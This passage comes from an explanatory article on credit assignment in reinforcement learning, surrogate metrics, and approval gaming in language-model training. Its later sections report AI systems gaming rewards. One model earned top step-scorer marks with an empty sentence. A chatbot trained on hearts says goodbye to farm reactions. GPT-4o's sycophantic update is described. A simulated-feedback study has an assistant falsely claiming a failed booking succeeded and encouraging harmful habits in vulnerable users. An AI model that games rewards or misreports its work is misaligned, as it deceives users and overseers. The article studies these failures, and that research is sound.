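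The ratio measures the action's causal effect because the agent chooses at random in a given state, as in an A/B test. *TreeHCA* (2026) points out that when the reward is either 0 or 1, as it is at the door, ranking actions by their ratio for successful episodes gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward.

Each time a door opens, the agent also raises the credit for picking up the key and lowers the credit for walking past. A Monte Carlo learner would update only the choice it had made.

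This removes the noise from the apples only if the agent can't see whether it has the key. In that case, the steps on the way to the door look the same with or without the key, so they contain no information about the first choice. Their ratios are 1, and the apples drop out of the formula. If the agent can see the key in its hand, each of these states reveals the first choice, the ratio is 2 or 0, and the apple noise returns. Hiding the key therefore helps this method, although it ruins TD learning. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention that the ratio could be based on later rewards instead of states, which would make the apples drop out in both cases.

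They also try a version based on the total return, but the apples make the return a poor indicator of whether the agent took the key. A return of 26 can come from the key and 25 apples, or from 26 apples without the key. These are almost equally likely, so the hindsight probability that the agent took the key is only 0.51.

They ran experiments on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. In one, which resembles the key game, the agent's first choice determines whether it gets a reward or a penalty at the end, and the states in between all look alike. When this chain was five steps long, a three-step TD method failed to learn a good estimate. Monte Carlo learning worked but got worse when the researchers added noisy rewards along the way. The hindsight method based on states handled the noise best, and the version based on returns did about as well as the standard method.

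In another task, the state-based method learned to use a shortcut faster. The last task had no delay, only two actions with overlapping noisy rewards. Both hindsight methods beat the standard one, but when the researchers hid the state, only the return-based version did. The learning curves for delayed effects come from chains of three or five steps, so they don't show how well the method would work on a chain of 50 steps.

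Estimating the hindsight probabilities is the main difficulty. Suppose the agent picks up the key in 1% of episodes. For an outcome unrelated to the key, the hindsight probability should also be 1%. If the network estimates 2%, the ratio is 2 instead of 1, and the agent wrongly credits the key for the outcome. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that it can be especially hard early in training, when the agent's actions have little to do with its returns. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language-model agents, for example in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

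### Jumping back through memory

Another group of methods gives the agent a searchable memory of the episode. In *temporal value transport*, which Hung and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent learns which memories to retrieve. If the agent recalls the key when it reaches the door, the algorithm takes the value the agent expects at the door and adds it as an extra reward at the step where the agent picked up the key, skipping the 50 steps in between. Pignatelli and colleagues list several later methods that also use associative memory.

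Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that this method isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy. Without discounting, the agent would get an extra reward of 1 for picking up the key and another 1 at the door. If it could take a coin worth 1.5 instead of the key, the coin would be the better choice, but the extra reward would make the key appear to be worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the door's own reward adds only 0.005 to the key's value, so the total is about right. The method is most useful when discounting has removed nearly all the credit that would otherwise reach the key.

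Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe the method as biased. They suggest using the memory to select past moments and hindsight probabilities to determine how much credit each one gets. This would help if the agent recalled the right moment along with several irrelevant ones.

### A value function as a surrogate index

A value function matches the definition of a surrogate index if the long-term outcome $Y$ is the remaining return $G_t$ and the surrogates are everything in the state at step $t$:

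$$\mu(s) = E[\,Y \mid S = s\,] \qquad\qquad v^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

In the key game, the treatment is the first action $A_0$, and the value function gives this action the right credit only if the surrogacy assumption holds:

$$G_t \perp A_0 \mid S_t$$

Once the agent's current state $S_t$ is known, its first action gives no further information about the remaining return. This follows from the *Markov property*, the standard assumption in reinforcement learning that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action, and from the policy using only the current state to choose each action. The next step therefore depends only on $S_t$, and each later step depends only on the state reached just before it, until the episode ends.

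If the agent can't see the key, a surrogate is missing. On the way to the door, the agent's forecast is 0.5 whether or not it picked up the key, so the estimated effect of doing so is zero, although the true effect is 1. The streaming service makes the same mistake when it judges its home page by viewing hours and misses subscribers' irritation.

The comparability assumption also has a counterpart here. As with the shop's chat assistant, old values may no longer hold once the policy changes. For example, a key has no value to an agent that never tries the door. The old values are also wrong if the environment changes, such as when someone replaces the lock.

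TD learning builds a long forecast out of many short ones, so it only requires data on how each state leads to the next. This is an advantage over an ordinary surrogate index, which requires data on people whose long-term outcomes are already known. With TD learning, an analyst could in principle predict retention over several years from a few weeks of data.

### Long-term effects from short experiments

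Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, apply this idea to changes that continue after the experiment ends, such as a new home page. They argue that the surrogacy assumption can't reasonably hold for such changes, because the changes keep affecting subscribers after the test.

They avoid the problem by making the treatment part of the forecast. Let $D$ be 1 for the new page and 0 for the old one, $Y$ this month's outcome, and $S'$ next month's state. van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, write the value of each page and the long-term effect as

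$$q(s,d) = E[\,Y + \gamma\, q(S',d) \mid S=s,\ D=d\,]$$

$$\text{effect} = E[\,q(S_0,1) - q(S_0,0)\,]$$

In an invented example with only one kind of subscriber, everyone pays 1 a month, and those who cancel never return. The old page keeps 90% of them from one month to the next and the new page keeps 92%. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, a subscriber is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.95\times0.90} = 6.90 \quad\text{with the old page and}\quad \frac{1}{1-0.95\times0.92} = 7.94 \quad\text{with the new one}$$

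The new page therefore adds 1.04 monthly payments per subscriber. A surrogate index measured after one month would give only 0.95 × 0.02 × 6.90 = 0.13, because it applies the old rate to the extra 2% of subscribers who stayed. The service would gain this much if it used the new page for one month and then went back to the old one. Tran and colleagues show that an index usually makes this error when a treatment is new and continuing, because the old data only cover what happens without it.

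Their method doesn't need old data, but it assumes that the pattern in the short experiment continues. If the new page keeps 92% of subscribers only while it is a novelty, the forecast will be much too high. The researchers allow behaviour to drift over time as long as the drift affects both groups equally.

In tests on simulated data from a streaming service, with treatments lasting from one period to 120, the method generally matched the true long-term effects using only two periods of data. A surrogate index measured in the second period was correct only for a treatment that lasted one period. The results were similar in a simulation of patients with sepsis, although the method was less accurate there for short treatments.

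Both simulations satisfied the Markov property by design. When the researchers added a hidden variable that determined how the visible state would change, the method seriously underestimated the effects. To address this, they propose recording many characteristics of each user, and van der Laan and colleagues suggest adding measurements from earlier periods or summaries of a person's history.

Even with the right variables, the test may provide little or no data on the states that matter later. Randomisation ensures that similar people get the old and new pages, but as van der Laan and colleagues point out, it doesn't ensure that anyone in the test reaches the states that subscribers will be in after a year. Suppose the new page eventually turns 20% of subscribers into heavy viewers, but only 1% of the test data comes from such people. Each of their records then has to count 20 times, so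 for the same amount of data, they contribute 20 times as much to the variance of the estimate as they would if they made up 20% of the test.

Van der Laan and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the form of the value function. For example, an analyst who has plenty of data on the old page can let its values take any shape, but assume that the difference between the pages follows a formula with only a few terms. The estimate can be much more precise if that formula is right. Otherwise, the method estimates the effect under the best approximation of that form, which may differ from the true effect.

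The two remedies work against each other. Recording more about each subscriber makes the Markov property more plausible but also spreads the data over more states. Ten additional yes-or-no characteristics divide each existing state into as many as 1,024, and a two-week test may include no subscribers in most of those states.

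## Assigning credit in long tasks done by language models

In the key game, one choice mattered and the reward came 50 steps later. A coding agent has the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a company asks it to fix a bug in a large program. The agent searches the files, runs commands, edits the code and submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the program. An automatic grader runs the program's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. This score is an *outcome reward*, a reward for the final result of an episode. A *process reward* is a reward for an intermediate step, such as finding the right file.

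A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. After an attempt, the training algorithm makes each token that the model wrote more or less likely, depending on the token's advantage $A_t$:

$$\text{change in the model} \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token, $s_t$ is all the text the model had as input at that point, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The sum can be very long. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition maths problem, and software agents use several times as many. Methods of credit assignment for language models differ mainly in how they derive all these advantages from one final result.

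### One number for the whole attempt

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The model tries the same task several times, and attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Suppose the agent tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$ = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

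If the model spent 20 turns of one successful attempt editing the wrong file and then undid the changes, each of those edits gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. Correct steps in a failed attempt each get −0.58.

GRPO works anyway because many of these errors cancel out. Suppose the agent edits the wrong file in one of the two successes and in five of the six failures. The advantages add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training discourages the mistake. If it happens in one success and three failures, the advantages cancel. But a mistake that occurs only once, in a success, gets +1.73 with nothing to offset it. GRPO needs many more groups to average out such cases, and long attempts contain more of them.

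The method takes less compute because the group's average replaces a second model that predicts values. However, it provides no training signal when all eight attempts at a task succeed or all eight fail. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. For example, a lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, warn that this may make training on long tasks unstable, and they also test leaving out the division.

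Agents trained in this way can get stuck. Zhang describes a 2025 study, RAGEN, in which agents fell into an "echo trap" and kept repeating safe actions, such as calling the same tool with the same input. RAGEN attributes the trap to noisy credit. Zhang treats the result as evidence that this can happen, not as a general law about long tasks.

### Re-running from the middle

One way to find out whether a step helped is to see how often the model succeeds from just before it and from just after it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, do this for maths problems. At each point between two steps of a solution, they have the model finish the solution $K$ times and take the share of correct answers as the value of that point:

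$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{K}, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

They normally used $K$ = 9. If three of nine re-runs succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of 5/9 = +0.56. A later step that leaves the success rate at eight of nine gets zero. One that lowers it to two of nine gets −0.67, even if the original attempt still reached the right answer. Most steps in their data had an advantage close to zero, so much of GRPO's training goes to text that made little difference.

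Nine re-runs give a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the share of re-runs that succeed has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 24 points. The estimate is unbiased, so the errors average out over many steps, and even a single re-run per point worked fairly well in the experiments.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a network to predict these values. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked its predictions against 256 re-runs from each point. For most of training, the network identified the best of five sampled next steps hardly more often than chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later steps vary more and resemble the training data less. These inaccurate predictions may be why GRPO, which doesn't distinguish between steps, often does as well as PPO.

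The re-runs add about 90 completions for a ten-step solution, and they made each round of training take up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and three times faster with the smaller one.

VinePPO ended with higher test accuracy than GRPO on two sets of maths problems, and its lead over the other methods was wider on the harder set. But the comparison somewhat favours VinePPO, because each method got the same number of training attempts per problem and VinePPO used extra computation for its re-runs. GRPO could have used that computation for larger groups. Zhang found no study that systematically compares many attempts with crude credit against fewer attempts with precise credit.

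Re-running is easy in maths because there is little to restore except the text so far. A coding agent has also changed files and started programs. To restart it from turn 30, a developer has to restore those too, and Zhang says that resetting such an environment can take from seconds to minutes. A web page may have changed in the meantime, and a real customer can't repeat half a conversation over and over. One method for agents, AgentPRM, therefore learns the value of each turn by temporal-difference learning, and its developers report needing an eighth of the data that labelling by re-runs requires. Researchers are also still trying to fix PPO's value network, and *TPPO* (2026) aims to do so without extra re-runs.

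### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, assigns credit to individual steps by using the overlap between attempts the model has already made. If an agent tries the same shopping task eight times, several attempts will reach the same page of search results. GiGPO collects every action the agent took from that page and compares the discounted returns that followed.

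In one example, an attempt at a shopping task opens the second item on a results page, which is the wrong one, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another attempt moves from the same page to the next page of results and never finds the item. If the purchase earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.95 per step, the three actions taken on the shared page (opening the second item, opening the first item and moving to the next page) have an average return of 0.60.

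| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO adds this step advantage $A^S$ to the attempt's overall advantage $A^E$, which it calculates much as GRPO does:

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

The experiments used $\omega$ = 1. In the example, the three actions are ranked correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit. It ranks below opening the right item only because the purchase came later. Without discounting, the two would get the same credit.

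Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that can take up to 50 steps, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
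| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's lead over GRPO is between 9 and 13 points, and it costs almost nothing. Matching the states and comparing the actions took 0.54 seconds in a training round of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper's figure of under 0.002% doesn't fit these times.)

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld more than 65% of them did, partly because agents early in training move in loops. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the developer also needs a rule for deciding when two states count as the same. Two coding agents that have edited different lines will rarely have identical files, and if no states match, GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO. A loose rule can match states that differ in ways that matter. If two attempts are on the same web page but only one already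 has the right item in its basket, the comparison will credit the next click with what an earlier click achieved. The agent that couldn't see its key had the same problem.

GiGPO is still used, for example in *State2State* (2026), and other methods extend it. Memory-R2 groups re-runs that start with matching agent memory, CRAFT compares sibling attempts, and A²TGPO groups turns. Another approach, CARL, updates the model only at the points where its choice of action was most uncertain, and matched full training with 72% fewer updates.

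Nobody can yet say which of these methods is best. Zhang's survey lists 56 methods up to July 2026, and their developers tested them on different models and tasks with different amounts of computation. Of the 42 papers he checked in full, only ten reported repeated training runs, so some of the published gains may be due to luck. Most of the tests used tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while real software tasks often take 50 to 100.

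### Training a model to score each step

A developer can also train a separate model, called a *process reward model* or step scorer, to score steps. It takes the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. Math-Shepherd, an early method, creates the training labels with re-runs like those of VinePPO. It labels a step correct if enough of the continuations from that step reach the right answer. The developer does these re-runs once, in advance, and scoring each new step then takes only a pass through the scorer.

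Steps in agent tasks are harder to label because, for example, whether a search query was good depends on what it returns. SWEET-RL addresses this by giving the scorer information during training that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. TARL uses another language model to judge each turn, and its developers report a pass rate more than 6% above strong reinforcement-learning baselines on a test of tool use.

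In maths, SPRO scores a step without a separate scorer by removing it from the solution and measuring how much less likely a correct answer becomes. Its developers report 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO. These results come from single studies. With the methods that use trained scorers, though not with re-runs, a model can also learn to write steps that get high scores without solving more problems.

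### Steps that score well without helping

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition. The reward came only from a step scorer, with no check of the final answer. They ran the experiment with two publicly available scorers.

With the first scorer, Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. With the second scorer, also called Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned a high reward because the scorer is designed to find errors and the sentence contains none.

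To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model scored 0.246 on average and the trained one 0.641, but the reworded solutions scored 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. The remaining 57% did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since rewording would also preserve a wrong argument that happened to score well.

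The experiment was a severe test. The small model could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of raising its score through better mathematics, and most developers would also reward correct answers. Still, the model learned to attack the scorer through ordinary training, without being told to.

One remedy is to change how the step scores are combined. If a solution's value is the sum of its step scores, a model can raise it by padding the solution with harmless steps. For example, four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 total 2.8. Five extra steps at 0.9 each raise the total to 7.3 without fixing the error. PURE, a method from 2025, replaces the sum with the lowest score still to come, so the extra steps add nothing and cannot offset the 0.1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that summing was a primary cause of this kind of gaming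 and that using the minimum substantially reduced it.

Using the lowest step score as the reward doesn't prevent every trick, because a solution with a single harmless step has a high minimum. Tiwari and colleagues also used this reward with the Qwen scorer, and in that run the model learned to write only one empty sentence.

A check of the final result would have caught this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code in which the reward for reasoning depends on how the code performs when it runs, so an empty sentence would get no reward. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend combining step scores with a check of the outcome, though they didn't test this. Another option is to keep training the scorer alongside the model, as a method called Cooper does, so that the model can't exploit the same weakness for long.

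Developers can also reward changes in a score instead of the score itself. Like RUDDER, SPA-RL takes this approach. It rewards changes in its estimate of an agent's progress, so a filler step that leaves the estimate unchanged gets no reward. In both methods, a correction at the end can cancel a false gain in the attempt's total reward, but the step that caused the gain may still get too much credit.

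### Do passing tests mean good code?

Most of these remedies rely on the final check, which has gaps of its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only the final answer may teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, because this gets more reward than giving up and as much as a proper derivation. This is a conjecture that the paper doesn't test in training. The difference would matter a great deal for a student's homework, but someone who only needs the number might not care.

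In coding, the company wants code that the program's maintainers will accept and that will still work next year, and the tests are a surrogate for this. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. All but 31 had passed the tests.

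Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

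METR studied finished models rather than training, but the result shows what an outcome reward based on tests might reinforce. If half of the passing patches are unacceptable, one of the two attempts that get +1.73 in the group of eight is typically a patch that a maintainer would send back. The finer methods for dividing credit would not correct this, because they would only identify more precisely which steps led to passing the tests.

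The gap may be smaller in practice. The agents had one try, while a human developer can revise a patch after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Test scores may also have been improving faster than acceptance, by an estimated 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 and the difference largely disappears if METR counts only models that were the best available when they came out. The study is still much stronger than METR's earlier comparison, which covered one model and 18 tasks and relied on METR's own reviewers.

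Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI notes that developers often write a test to check a particular change, so it may fail a correct solution that works differently. In a group with two successes, such a solution would get −0.58. These wrong rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid code.

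A maintainer's approval is an early signal, because it comes before anyone has used the code. METR's reviews were hypothetical and took place in private copies of the projects, so they can't show which patches would have lasted. To train a model on whether patches last, a developer would have to record months later which ones had caused new bugs or needed rewriting, and then work out which of perhaps a hundred turns in the attempt led to each result.

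## What happens when a system is trained on a surrogate

A company can use a set of tests to compare two finished coding agents or to train an agent to pass them. Flaws in the tests matter far more in training, and the same is true of clicks, ratings and surrogate indices. An analyst who measures a new home page with an index needs it to be roughly right about one page, which was not designed to score well on the index. A company that optimises the index tries many pages and keeps the one with the highest score, so it is especially likely to keep a page that the index overrates.

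### The best of a hundred candidates

Suppose a streaming service has 100 candidate pages whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The index scores each page as its true value plus an independent error with the same spread. If the service picks a page at random, the score is right on average. If it picks the page with the highest score, that score averages about 3.5, but the page's true value averages only about 1.8.

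The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That gives 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. The formula for how much of a score is real comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If $V$ is the true value, $X$ the error and $U = V + X$ the score, all with an average of zero, then

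$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

Here the fraction is one half, so half of the winning score is value and the other half is luck.

The service still does much better than it would by choosing at random, though with a perfect index it would have picked a page worth 2.5. With 10,000 candidates, the winner would score 5.4 and be worth 2.7, so a longer search finds a better page but widens the gap between its score and its value. A noisier index makes the result much worse. If the errors have three times the spread of the true values, the winner among 100 pages scores 7.9 and is worth 0.8.

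Under these assumptions, optimising harder can disappoint but it can't make things worse. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it can. They let a large reward model stand in for human evaluators, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When the researchers simply picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed the curve

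$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected responses have moved from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so something else must be happening.

### When a few errors are enormous

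A surrogate's errors may usually be small but occasionally huge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution.

In an invented example, half of the candidates are good (worth +1) and half are bad (worth −1), and each candidate's score is its worth plus an error. The chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. A good candidate needs an error above 2 to score above 3, which has a chance of 1/8, and a bad one needs an error above 4, which has a chance of 1/64. So 89% of the candidates that score above 3 are good. That share falls to 65% for scores above 10 and 55% for scores above 30. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, more than 99% of the candidates that score above 3 would be good, and a stricter threshold would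 raise that share further.

If errors of 29 and 31 are almost equally common, we can infer little from a very high score except that the error was large. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent and their tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true values, the average true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the selected candidates' average grows without bound.

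Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models and found mostly light ones, although one test was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but less so about the general case, because the favourable results also require the error to be unrelated to the true value, which they think is false in practice.

### Actions missing from the old data

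In the selection argument, each candidate's error is random. A system in training can also change its behaviour until it finds an action that reliably produces a large error.

Athey and colleagues describe an action of this kind, a clickbait advertisement that gets clicks from people who don't want the item. Suppose 4% of viewers click an informative advertisement and 10% of those buy, for a purchase rate of 0.4%. With a clickbait headline, 12% click but only 1% of those buy, for a purchase rate of 0.12%. An index fitted to the informative advertisement would forecast 1.2% for the clickbait. A program that writes thousands of headlines and keeps those with the most clicks will almost certainly run into this problem, though an analyst judging one honest advertisement might never see it.

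A company finds that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement now rises because of the notification, rather than because people liked a change enough to come back. A participant at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this *metric gaming*.

The same thing can happen to the streaming service, whose index adds 0.05 to the predicted chance of staying for each weekly return day. Suppose daily notifications add 0.6 return days a week and no viewing. The index forecasts a gain of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points of retention. The forecast is the same whether the extra visits make people value the service more, people open the app, dismiss the notification and forget it, or 2% of them cancel in irritation. The new home page, which did increase viewing,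 had a forecast gain of only 1.1 points, so a company that chooses the higher forecast would pick the notifications. If it kept adding them until everyone in the control group opened the app seven days a week, the index would forecast 97% retention instead of 77%.

A treatment can improve a surrogate and harm the outcome even when nobody is optimising anything, which is known as the surrogate paradox. Optimisation makes this more likely because the easiest way to raise a surrogate often does nothing for the outcome. For example, a streaming service can raise a surrogate with a notification that takes an afternoon to set up, instead of a better series that takes a year to make.

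### Where approval gaming comes back

Metric gaming becomes approval gaming when the surrogate is somebody's opinion. Three questions, which follow from the arguments above and are not an established test, help to identify where a system trained on a surrogate is exposed to it:

- Does the surrogate pass through a judgement that the system can influence?
- Did anyone measure its link to the outcome under behaviour like the present behaviour?
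- Do late outcomes ever correct it?

A rating of a chatbot's advice depends partly on how the chatbot presented it. The judge can also be a program, like the step scorer that gave full marks to an empty sentence. If the system can influence the judgement, earlier evidence that good ratings went with good advice may no longer apply once the system is trained to get good ratings. Late outcomes can show which highly rated advice was bad, but someone has to record them and use them to change the reward.

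When the answers to these questions are unfavourable, a surrogate can still be useful, but a rising score becomes weaker evidence of improvement the longer training goes on. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the first part of the optimisation produced real improvement.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable numbers, and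 it decided to release the update.

The surrogates depended on judgements that the model could influence. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also used these clicks and side-by-side preferences to evaluate the result. Flattery would raise both the reward and the A/B test results, so the test couldn't independently check the reward.

Return visits favored the same version as ratings did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports, citing four employees, that users in the test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. A person may return every day because a chatbot is useful or because it keeps telling them that they are brilliant. OpenAI had also worked with MIT researchers on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT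 most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harms anyone, but it gives little reason to treat daily use as a sign of benefit.

It is unclear whether anyone had measured the link between approval and benefit in models that behaved similarly. OpenAI says thumbs data are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That experience presumably came from models whose main reward still limited flattery. OpenAI's account mentions no study of whether approval still tracked benefit once the new reward was in place.

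Late outcomes played no part in the launch decision. OpenAI corrected the model because users complained publicly as soon as the update was out. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. This quick response depended on the flattery being blatant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI went back to, from late March, was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. That version had a milder form of the same fault and had been in use for a month without prompting a rollback.

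The case fits the three questions well, but anyone who asks them afterwards already knows which answers to look for. OpenAI published no figures for the effect of each change. The company has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, which would have made a difference here because the testers had noticed something. But the incentive remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

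### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment on its own chatbot was more informative because Meta varied how strongly it optimised. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the "Love" reaction, a heart users can attach to a response, as a quick signal connected with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14, after adjustment for how much they had used the chatbot. A thumbs-up was less strongly linked to retention.

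The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Its average score closely tracked the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts. The researchers then trained two versions of a Llama model with the heart reward added to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a baseline on at least a million prompts each.

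| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The strongly optimised model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation, sometimes several turns in a row. Both optimised models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

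The extra goodbyes were the most visible trick but probably accounted for little of the gain. About 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% rise means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. There were about 2,080 extra goodbyes per 100,000 messages, and at twice the usual rate of hearts they would account for only about two of those 28. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues also observed. Whether the change in tone was gaming depends on whether people were better off with a more cheerful but less helpful assistant.

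Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are linked with retention, but report no effect on retention. Even if the link were entirely causal, a rise of 0.028 percentage points in the rate of hearts would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, and a 16% fall in the helpfulness score could easily outweigh that. Hearts also depend on a judgement that the chatbot can influence, and the researchers validated them on models that had not been trained to get hearts. They leave optimising for retention or trust to future work.

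### Training on thumbs from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far approval gaming could go by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when the assistant reports the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. A user who was told the booking had gone through would find out the truth at the airport, long after giving the rating.

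In another setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model. An average rating over all users would also look good, since 98% of them would get good advice.

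The experiments show that ordinary training can produce such behaviour in a model that starts out safe. They can't show how often real users would reward it, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gullible. Williams and colleagues considered a trial with real people too costly and possibly unethical.

### Refitting on new behaviour

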